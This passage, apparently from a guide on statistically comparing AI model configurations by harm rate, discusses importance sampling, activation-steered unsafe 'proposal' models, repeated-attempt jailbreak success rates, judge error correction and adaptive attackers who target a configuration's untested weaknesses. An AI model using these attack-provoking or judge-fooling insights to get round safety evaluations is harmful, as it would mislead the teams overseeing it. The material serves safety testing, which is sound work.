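| B | 3% | 0.17% | 0.2% |

Configuration B might have a filter trained on known attacks but answer everyday questions carelessly. In a test of 500 attack prompts, A produces about 40 harmful outputs and B about 15, so the team almost always chooses B. Adding attack prompts would only make the team more confident in this wrong choice.

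Which prompts are hard depends on the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the most effective version was different for each of three models. A team that builds its hard set from prompts that drew harmful answers from its current configuration will therefore make that configuration look worse than the others.

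Raising the temperature is another way to provoke failures, and its effect also varies by model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that Gemma 3N's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 7.6 percent as the temperature went from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8 to 3 percent between temperatures of 0 and 0.8. Changing the temperature also means the team is testing a system it doesn't plan to deploy.

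Asking the same question many times can also change a ranking. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave one answer per request without randomness, both answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. Llama looked safer up to about 1,000 random answers per request, but after 10,000 it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests, compared with 63.9 percent for Qwen. These percentages measure how many requests a persistent user could eventually get answered, which is different from the harm rate. A team should decide which of the two to minimise before it compares configurations.

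Public attack collections differ from ordinary traffic. Using two measures of text similarity, Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The collections may still resemble what real attackers send, but nobody has published a large sample of such traffic for comparison. Without some reason to link the two kinds of prompt, finding no harmful outputs on one places no upper limit on the harm rate on the other.

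### Importance sampling

If the team knows what share of its real traffic is attack prompts, it can test a larger share and correct for this afterwards. It multiplies the harm rate on attack prompts by 0.01 and the rate on other prompts by 0.99, which are their shares of real traffic, then adds the two. The ranking then applies to real traffic, but the estimates are not always more precise. In the example above, if half of the 500 runs use attack prompts, the standard error of A's harm rate falls from 0.14 to 0.09 percentage points. B's rises from 0.20 to 0.26 points, because most of B's harm comes from the ordinary prompts, which get only about half as many runs.

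*Importance sampling* applies the same correction to individual samples. Angell and colleagues use it for the answers to a single prompt. They build an unsafe version of the model, the *proposal*, by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then collect k answers from the proposal and estimate the harm probability of the original model as

(1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

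Here p(x) is the probability that the original model writes answer x, q(x) is the probability that the proposal does, and h(x) is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal gives one half the time, with each harmful answer equally common relative to the others. Each harmful answer then has a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate comes out near 0.0001 with an error of about 4 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to be as precise.

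In practice, the weights vary from answer to answer, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues therefore bring the proposal closer to the original model, for example by using the proposal only for the first few words and letting the original model finish. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out prompts on which ordinary sampling had found no harm, so the comparison doesn't cover the rarest cases.

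The estimate is right on average only if the proposal can produce every kind of harmful answer that the original model can. If it hardly ever produces one kind, most tests will miss that kind and give an estimate that is too low yet looks precise. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. For requests about illegal goods, the method's estimates averaged 0.57 percent over five repetitions, compared with 0.25 percent from 10,000 ordinary samples. For hate and harassment, the method gave 2.1 percent, compared with 3.8 percent from ordinary sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues were presenting a competing method and may not have tuned this one as carefully. But errors of about a factor of two are as large as the difference between A and B, so they could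 easily reverse the order of two configurations.

Changing the definition of harm after sampling causes a similar problem. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a generated story as toxic, which made toxic stories about 6.6 times as common. The importance-sampling estimate based on samples drawn for the original threshold was 58 percent too low, because the proposal distribution had concentrated on the most toxic stories.

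Their own method samples only from the original model, so it needs no proposal distribution. It keeps a fixed number of half-written answers and pauses periodically to group them by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies answers in the small groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. With the best grouping, it was as precise on one toxic-story prompt as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples, but with a grouping based only on the toxicity score of the unfinished text, it was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

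Another approach, *multilevel splitting*, turns one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one in ten of the remaining samples passes each of six successively stricter thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million, and the evaluator never has to observe it directly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the internal activations of language models with one to four layers. It was often the most accurate method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, it did worse than a method that tended to overestimate but whose errors varied less from case to case. Consistent errors do less harm when choosing between configurations, because overestimating every harm rate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

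All of these methods except reweighting by traffic need access to the model's internals or exact output probabilities, so a team that uses models through a provider's interface usually can't apply them. They also provoke failures on purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that this may be dangerous when the failures are severe, for example if an agent under test can act on real systems.

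### Graded severity scores

A yes-or-no label discards information about near misses. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted an answer as harmful from 0.75 up. A team could instead average the scores, or count every answer that scores at least 0.25. If such answers were ten times as common as harmful ones for every configuration, 4,000 runs would again be enough to find A nine times in ten. Graded scores can also break a tie between two configurations that gave no harmful answers.

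Near misses may not occur in proportion to real harm, however. A configuration that explains frankly why it won't help with a request may score 0.25 more often than one that gives a curt refusal, without ever causing harm. In Broadwater's test of 90 prompts with 100 answers each, the comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
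|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The above and incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma is worse in every row, but if only incoherent answers counted, GPT-OSS would be worse, with 6.1 percent against almost none for Gemma. The choice of definition could therefore reverse the order of two configurations with similar rates of real harm. A team that uses near misses should check that they rise and fall with harmful outputs, using data that contains enough harmful outputs, perhaps from older configurations.

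### Calculating probabilities instead of sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. Once a partial answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too, so they add its whole probability to the total. The total is a certain lower bound on the true probability of harm, with no statistical error, because it leaves out only the branches that the search did not reach.

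A lower bound from tree search can detect harm that sampling misses. For a question about robbing a bank, Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful answer in ordinary samples totalling 1,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, the tree search proved that the probability of harm was at least 1.8 in 100 million at a temperature of 1. Sampling gave an upper limit of about 10 percent, so the true probability could be anywhere between these limits, a range of more than six orders of magnitude.

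Lower bounds alone can't rank configurations. If B has a higher lower bound than A, the search may only have found more of B's harmful branches. To show that A is safer, the team needs an upper limit for A that is below the lower bound for B. When harm is rare, establishing that upper limit still takes a very large number of runs with no harmful output. The method also covers only one prompt at a time. In three of the four published experiments, outputs were labelled harmful if they contained a word from a short banned list. In one of them, this rule flagged answers that warned against hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi and then named a common network tool.

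Calculating the probability of harm is most useful when every prompt has a small chance of causing it. If each prompt had the same 0.1 percent chance, calculating it exactly for one prompt would give the harm rate. If instead one prompt in a thousand always causes harm, the team still has to find such a prompt, and exact probabilities for the others don't help.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

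In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability of a harmful response to each test prompt to predict failures that no test has yet produced. In most of their experiments, they calculate the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses other wordings. They transform the ten highest probabilities so that the results fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to predict, for example, the probability of a harmful response to the riskiest of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900.

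For prompts seeking instructions for dangerous substances, the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The forecasts depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, so an attacker who adapts to the model can make them wrong.

Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) tried to estimate output probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 by extrapolating from a model's internal activations. Ordinary sampling can't measure such low probabilities, because seeing no such outputs is about as likely at 10⁻¹⁰ as at 10⁻²⁰. In language models with one to four layers, extrapolation beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling over prompts. However, extrapolation can give an estimate even when nobody can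 find a prompt that causes the failure.

Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten can be useful for planning, but they are too rough for choosing between similar configurations. In 223 settings, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to decide which of two language models should write attack prompts for a fixed cost. The better choice was the model whose most effective prompt had the higher probability of success. The forecast was right 63 percent of the time, while always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54 percent of the time. The forecast was right 79 percent of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, but B's harm rate is only twice A's.

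## Judges that err more for some configurations than for others

The calculations so far assume that the judge labels every output correctly. A real judge misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If a configuration's true harm rate is p, its observed rate is

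q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 1 percent of A's outputs and 2 percent of B's are harmful. The judge catches 90 percent of the harmful outputs from both, but also flags 2 percent of A's harmless outputs and only 0.5 percent of B's. On average, it then flags 2.9 percent of A's outputs and 2.3 percent of B's. B looks safer about 72 percent of the time with 500 runs each, and 97 percent of the time with 5,000 runs each.

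False positives matter so much because nearly all outputs are harmless. In this example, about two thirds of A's flags are false. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which tested judges on planted clinical errors, found a similar problem. Only 25 percent of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1 percent of cases contained a real fault, and 63 percent would be correct if 5 percent did.

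With a sensitivity of 90 percent, the judge reverses the order of A and B once it flags A's harmless outputs about 0.9 percentage points more often than B's. In the rare version of the example, a difference of 0.09 points is enough. Differences in sensitivity matter less because they affect only the harmful outputs. If there were no false positives, the order would reverse only if the judge caught B's harmful outputs less than half as often as A's.

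If the judge's error rates are the same for both configurations, the observed gap is (s − f) times the true gap, so the order is correct but the gap is harder to detect. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the gap between A and B shrinks only from 1 point to 0.88, but the false flags add noise. Detecting the difference with 80 percent power takes about 6,500 runs per configuration instead of 2,316.

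### How judges err on safety labels

A judge can treat configurations differently without knowing which one wrote an output, because configurations write differently. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents. The judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of the successful runs in the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18 to 48 percent of those in the longest third. A system prompt that makes an agent take more steps could therefore change its score without changing its behaviour in any way that matters.

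*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research integrity. As judges, GPT-5.5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 90.8 percent of responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5 percent. Agreement with the annotators was lowest for covert requests. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3 percent of the full set, which suggests that they often make the same mistakes and that a second judge would not reveal them.

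Judges differ in which kind of error they make more often. In a sample of 400 judgments, *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety in South Asian languages, found 33 unsafe answers that the judge had passed and 15 safe answers that it had flagged. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its prompt contained no examples. Another judge mostly raised false alarms.

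A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) added irrelevant details, such as version numbers, to the written safety policy. This changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A team that edits its judge's prompt between testing A and testing B could create a gap in their measured results larger than the real one.

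Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where a judge reversed the ranking of two models, though on exam answers rather than harm. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, with a 95 percent interval of 7.9 to 17.3 points. A second judge also ranked Gemma below Qwen.

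### Correcting the observed rate

If the team knows s and f, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and estimate s and f from a *calibration set*, a collection of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. With n runs, m₁ harmful calibration outputs and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

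[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

For A, with 500 runs and a calibration set of 200 harmless and 100 harmful outputs, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. With a perfect judge, it would be 0.44 points. If the team knew s and f exactly, it would still be 0.85 points, because false flags add noise.

Nearly all of the calibration uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so the team should use most of its human labels on harmless outputs. The best ratio for A, from the variance formula, is about 46 harmless outputs to one harmful output. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the ratio with a pilot of, say, ten outputs of each kind. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the judge will flag none of the ten harmless outputs about 82 percent of the time, so a safety team needs a larger pilot.

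Using one calibration set for every configuration takes less labelling than making a separate set for each. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the calibration set has a different mix of harmful and harmless outputs from the test, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is harmful. If the errors also depend on the configuration, a shared correction can't repair the ranking, because it subtracts the same number from every observed rate and divides by the same number, which leaves the order unchanged.

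In the example, error rates measured on A's outputs would give A the correct rate of 1 percent. B would get (2.29 − 2)/0.88, or 0.33 percent, when its true rate is 2 percent. Ameur and colleagues give the general formula for this bias. Restated for harm rates, with s₀ and f₀ for the judge's error rates on the calibration set, it is

[p(s − s₀) + (1 − p)(f − f₀)] / (s₀ − f₀)

The denominator makes the bias larger when the judge is weak. In Fiedler's biology test, the shared correction increased the false 12.7-point deficit to 33 points. Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. A more stable method that also uses separate labels put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with an interval, and treating a low value or a large difference between models as a warning.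 For Mistral Large, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose transcripts affected the judge differently. The shared correction recovered the true ranking in none of 250 repetitions, and its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 1.6 percent of the time. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority is not a general remedy, because it makes the judge more consistent on every transcript, including those it usually gets wrong.

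### Why the judge alone is not enough

The theorem of Ao and colleagues, that automatic scores alone cannot guarantee the right choice, holds because the same scores can fit two opposite rankings. Suppose the judge flags 3 percent of the outputs of each of two configurations, X and Y, and misses nothing. If all of X's flags are correct and two thirds of Y's are false, Y is safer. If the reverse is true, X is safer. The judge's records look the same in both cases, so a procedure that relies on them picks X with the same probability r in both. It is wrong with probability r in the first case and 1 − r in the second, and one of these is at least one half, regardless of the number of runs.

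Human audits provide the missing information, but the team has to choose which outputs to audit and weight the results carefully. Audits are most useful on suspicious outputs, but the average over those outputs is not the overall harm rate. Ao and colleagues show that this average can also reverse a ranking. In their example, higher scores are better and the judge's scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. People check every output that scores above 0.5 and one in ten of the others. As the number of audits grows, the average over audited outputs approaches 0.70 for a configuration whose true average quality is 0.5, and 0.32 for one whose true average quality is 0.625.

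The remedy is to weight each audit by the inverse of its probability, which statisticians call *inverse-propensity weighting*. If the team audits one in twenty of the unflagged outputs, each harmful output it finds there stands for twenty. Ao and colleagues start from the judge's score F for every run and add a correction when a person has checked it:

F + (A/π) × (Y − F)

Here Y is the human label, A is 1 if the run was audited and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of that audit. The average of this quantity over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate, however bad the judge is. The team has to decide each audit by a random draw, record π, and keep it above zero, because any amount of harm could go undetected in a kind of output that nobody ever checks.

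The table shows this applied to A and B, with the unequal judge from the start of this section and 10,000 runs per configuration. People audit every flagged output and 5 percent of the rest.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 288 | 229 |
| Harmful outputs among them | 90 | 180 |
| Harmful outputs the judge missed | 10 | 20 |
| Human audits | 774 | 718 |
| Harmful share of audited outputs | 11.7% | 25.2% |
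| Weighted estimate of the harm rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The weighted estimates have standard errors of 0.17 points for A and 0.24 for B. If people labelled every output instead, the team could compare A and B equally well with about 3,400 runs of each. That is far fewer runs than the audit plan needs, but it takes 6,800 human labels instead of about 1,500. At 82 cents a run, the audit plan saves money only if a human review costs more than about $2. For quick reviews at 20 cents, labelling every output is cheaper. The audit plan saves money when runs are cheap or when an expert has to read a long transcript.

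The guarantee comes from the random audits, and the judge's quality affects only how many audits are needed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were biased in one direction, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed together on about 8 percent of cases. The method's intervals stayed valid in all three settings, and it needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a formula for how many human ratings are needed, based on how well the automatic ratings predict them.

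### The PP-LUCB algorithm

Ao and colleagues combine this estimate with LUCB, the rule that keeps testing the current leader and its closest challenger. They call the result PP-LUCB, for "prediction-powered lower and upper confidence bound". It picks the two configurations and stops as LUCB does, with three changes:

1. The judge scores every output, and a random draw decides whether a person audits it as well.
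2. The harm rates and their confidence sequences come from the corrected scores.
3. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, every configuration gets an extra run, so that none drops out of testing for good.

The audit probability can depend on the judge's score and on the kind of case. An efficient rule makes it proportional to the typical size of the judge's error for that score and kind of case. If the error has a variance of 0.25 for one type of request and 0.05 for another, the team would audit the first type about 2.2 times as often. If the best configuration is unique, the algorithm eventually stops and chooses it with at least the required probability. The guarantee still holds if audits come back late, but the team has to wait for them before it can stop.

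At low harm rates, the guarantee requires too many runs to be practical. The confidence sequences have to account for the largest correction that a single audit could cause, which grows as the minimum audit probability falls. With a minimum of 10 percent, separating A from B would take more than 100 million runs of each. A team could still choose the configuration with the lowest weighted estimate after a fixed number of runs, but without the formal guarantee.

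### Savings in human review

In a March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues simulated four configurations with true scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, where an audit cost 20 times as much as a judge's score. Auditing at a constant rate cost 1,552 units in total, and concentrating audits where the judge was least reliable cut that to 809. In another simulation, where the judge's errors differed between configurations, relying on the judge alone never picked the right configuration.

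On real data, the algorithm's results depended on how far the best configurations led the next best. In a test of three configurations for sorting support tickets, each a model with its own prompt, the best led the second by 0.17. With people auditing 10 percent of outputs, the algorithm chose the best one in all 40 trials. In a test of six ticket-handling designs, the best two were tied and led the third by about 0.015. The algorithm chose one of the two in 75 percent of trials with about 6 percent of outputs audited, and in 85 percent with half audited. Every trial reached its 500-round limit without meeting the stopping condition. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people had compared six chatbots, the algorithm picked GPT-4, the best, in only 32 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent for random guessing.

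The November revision also reports a test with four configurations in which none of 1,000 repetitions of PP-LUCB stopped within 2,000 rounds. Ao and colleagues now put more weight on a different way to save labels, using one label for several configurations. In a test on BANKING77, a set of questions from bank customers, four configurations had to identify what each of 385 customers wanted. One human label per question was enough to check all four answers. The configurations disagreed on 47 questions, so the other 338 could not affect the comparison.

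Finding a configuration within one percentage point of the best took 222 labels on average when the questions were sampled at random from the whole set, and 28 when they were sampled only from the disagreements. Including the cost of producing the answers, the saving was 82 percent, and choosing more cleverly among the disagreements saved another 9 percent of the remaining cost. This works for safety tests if the label depends only on the prompt, as with a list of requests that every configuration must refuse. If harm depends on what the answer contains, a person has to read each answer.

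Ao and colleagues also give an algorithm that jointly chooses which configurations to run on a prompt and whether to buy a label. In simulations with three configurations, it cost 11 percent less than testing them one at a time when their results were independent, and 56 percent less when they were correlated. The algorithm requires a finite list of possible statistical models that includes the true one, and few safety teams could write such a list.

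### When a weak judge still ranks correctly

The theorem of Ao and colleagues allows the judge's errors to differ between configurations in any way. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) study a more restricted case, in which a judge gives yes-or-no labels, has the same error rates for every candidate, and flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones. Given enough data, such a judge ranks the candidates correctly even if its error rates are high and unknown, because the rate at which it flags outputs rises steadily with the true rate of harmful ones. They also show that when judges favour their own answers, two judges are still enough to rank four or more candidates if each judge treats all candidates other than itself equally.

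The result does not extend to scores with three or more levels. Suppose a judge rates 20 percent of X's outputs as borderline and the rest as harmless, and rates 5 percent of Y's as borderline and 10 percent as severe. With severity scored 0, 1 or 2, X averages 0.20 and Y averages 0.25. But the judge may respond to tone, rating every politely worded severe output as borderline and two thirds of the truly borderline outputs as severe. If X's 20 percent are all severe and Y's 15 percent are all borderline, the true averages are 0.40 and 0.15. A team that switches from yes-or-no labels to severity grades to get more information from rare harms therefore also needs human labels to check the grades.

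Vossler and colleagues tested two weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on 19 models' answers to exam questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, ranking the models by the average of the two judges' scores gave a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking. A statistical model that allowed for the judges' errors raised this to 0.82. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that rankings based on safety labels were more stable, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.98 with the original ranking across 1,000 simulations in which labels were randomly flipped. *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges that random flips don't imitate a judge that favours one model's style. A high correlation over the whole ranking also doesn't guarantee that the top place is right.

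Whether the judge's errors are similar enough across configurations depends on how the configurations differ. Two that share a model and differ in one instruction probably write in much the same way, but configurations built on different models may not. The assumption of similar errors fails badly if the judge is also part of one configuration, as in Abdulkadir's search, where the same classifier filtered the answers and then scored them.

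Uneven judge errors are less likely to reverse a comparison when the gap between two configurations is large. To make H look safer than A, the judge would have to flag A's harmless outputs about 8 percentage points more often than H's. To make B look safer than A, a difference of 0.9 points would be enough. The team can therefore use the judge alone to drop the worst configurations and reserve human audits for the close comparisons.

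Having a person check every flag can also remove the false positives. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent for all eight configurations, the 4,000 runs produce about 250 flags, which would cost $50 to review at 20 cents each. The judge may still miss harm more often for one configuration than for another, for example by overlooking four in five of D's politely worded harmful outputs. In that case, a random audit of 100 of D's unflagged outputs would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that the judge missed.

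## Harm rates that change with the test set-up

A configuration's harm rate depends on the *set-up*, which consists of the prompts, the scoring rule and the test conditions, such as how many attempts an attacker gets. Even with a perfect judge, the team would therefore have to decide which set-up to use. If A is safer in one set-up and B in another, more runs in either one can't show which the team should deploy.

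### Three models in every possible order

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) looked for such reversals among three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5). The five benchmarks cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) and needless refusals (XSTest).

For each benchmark, the study varied the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the model's text, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. The scoring method either extracted a label from the text the model wrote or compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. The full grid had 612 scores, each for one model on one benchmark in one set-up.

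The third column of the table covers the pair of models whose order was least stable. It gives the share of set-ups in which the model that usually scored lower scored higher instead.

| Benchmark | Set-ups | Set-ups that reversed the usual order | Rankings found, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
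| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any ranking of the three models by choosing the set-up. Some of the reversals in the table come from mixing the two scoring methods, which measure different things. When only written answers are counted, the TruthfulQA figure falls to 36.1 percent and the BBQ figure to 25 percent, but the ToxiGen and XSTest figures don't fall.

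Li and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen 2.5, through three widely used evaluation packages with nominally the same set-up. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages handle answers differently. On TruthfulQA, for example, one compares the probabilities of the full answers, and another compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. A team that tests configuration A in one package and configuration B in another could therefore see a gap many times larger than the real one.

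The study is strong evidence that reversals happen, but weaker evidence about how much they matter. A set-up counts as a reversal even if the two models differ by a single question, so near-ties may explain many of the reversals. All six orders appeared on XSTest only when the most random text-generation setting was included. Without it, five appeared. The models were small and compressed to fit consumer hardware, and none of the benchmarks tests jailbreaks. XSTest measures excessive refusal, so it does not rank models by harm.

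Some of this variation doesn't affect the team with eight assistants, because each configuration fixes its system prompt and temperature. The wording of the test questions and the scoring method can still vary.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, found similar sensitivity with harmful requests. They tested seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on the AdvBench prompts and switched three elements on or off: a cautious system prompt, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and an attack. Even small changes shifted the attack success rates significantly. Such shifts don't change the ranking of the models if every model's rate shifts equally, but that isn't guaranteed.

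### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They consider a comparison meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that the measured rates are sound estimates of those quantities.

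To state what a harm rate estimates, an evaluator needs a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have, and what resources and information they can use. Studies often omit some of these details, especially the number of attempts.

One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, in which Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89 percent and GCG had 31 percent. But the rate for Generation Exploitation came from the best of 392 answers to each request, and the rate for GCG came from a single answer. If each attempt at a request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed 98 percent of the time.

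Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, without any attack. An earlier study had reported a success rate of 31 percent from one attempt per request. With 50 attempts per request at a very high temperature, the rate was 83 percent, close to the 88 percent that study reported for its best attack, though with a different judge.

The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking, as it did for Llama and Qwen in the test by Angell and colleagues. This can happen when one configuration's failures come from a few requests and another's from many. Suppose X always answers the same fifth of the harmful requests and never the rest, while Y has a 20 percent chance of answering each request on any attempt. Both have a single-attempt harm rate of 20 percent. After 50 attempts per request, X has still answered only a fifth, while Y has answered nearly all. Chouldechova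 and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they raised the temperature. The single-attempt rate hardly changed, except at the highest settings, but success within 49 attempts became much more likely.

Their main examples of invalid measurement are prompts that aren't harmful and judges whose errors differ between systems. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A team that used such prompts would favour configurations that refuse harmless questions.

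Kaur accepts these criticisms but disagrees that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The earlier calculations for clean sheets show which claims a given number of runs can support. Kaur agrees that the harm rate depends on the attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model, so each claim applies only to the set-up used in those runs.

The two positions are compatible. The team can satisfy conceptual coherence by testing all eight configurations in one set-up, and Kaur's calculations then apply to the results. But the calculations can't show whether that set-up resembles the use the team cares about.

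### Attackers who adapt to the chosen configuration

A fixed list of attack prompts measures how well a configuration withstands attackers who don't adapt to it. After deployment, attackers can study the chosen configuration and concentrate on whatever works, so the relevant harm rate is the one at its weakest point.

Selection makes this problem worse because it favours configurations whose weak points are missing from the team's list of attacks. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and each of the eight configurations fails 1 percent of the time against nine of them and 30 percent of the time against the tenth, which differs at random from one configuration to another. The team's list covers five kinds. A configuration with a listed weakness shows an average harm rate of 6.8 percent, while one with an unlisted weakness shows 1 percent. The team will almost certainly find at least one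 configuration with an unlisted weakness and choose it. An attacker who tries all ten kinds will then find one that succeeds 30 percent of the time, as with any of the other configurations.

A ninth configuration that failed 3 percent of the time against every kind of attack would be far safer against this attacker, but it would lose the test because its measured rate would be three times the winner's.

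The direct remedy is to let a tester attack each finalist adaptively, with equal effort. This takes many runs because, under Kaur's rule, a whole campaign counts as one trial. If campaigns succeed against one configuration 30 percent of the time and against another 60 percent, the sample-size formula gives about 40 campaigns for each. With a hundred runs per campaign, that is 4,000 runs per configuration, as many as the team has in total.

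It takes fewer resources to use adaptive testing to find weaknesses and a fixed test to compare configurations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that change tasks and environments in response to a model's behaviour. When the agents expose a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI builds a fixed test from the finding. The team should attack all the finalists before building such a test, so that the test isn't biased against one of them.

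### Rates that drift during testing

Harm rates may drift during a test if a provider swaps the model. The judge may change too, which can reverse a ranking even if the change affects every configuration equally.

Suppose the old judge makes no mistakes, and halfway through testing the team switches to one that flags 2 percent of harmless outputs as harmful. An adaptive rule has given A most of its runs late in the test, so the new judge scores 80 percent of A's runs and 20 percent of B's. A's measured harm rate then averages 2.6 percent and B's averages 2.4 percent, although their true rates are still 1 and 2 percent. UCB-E and Track-and-Stop are open to this error because they give configurations different shares of each period's runs. Sequential halving avoids it if the team mixes the configurations' runs within each round, since the configurations still in the test then have equal numbers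 of runs from every period.

Mixing the runs doesn't help when only one configuration changes. If a provider's update raises A's harm rate from 1 to 3 percent after 600 runs, and the team then does 600 more, the pooled estimate will be about 2 percent. A will look as safe as B even though it is now worse. Comparing A's first 600 runs with its last 600 would detect the change about 70 percent of the time.

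The paired betting test keeps its false-positive guarantee when harm rates drift, as long as B is never worse than A. But if B's harm rate was higher than A's early on and later fell, the early prompts can still push the bettor's wealth past the threshold. A rejection therefore shows that B was worse at some time during the test, which may no longer be true at launch.

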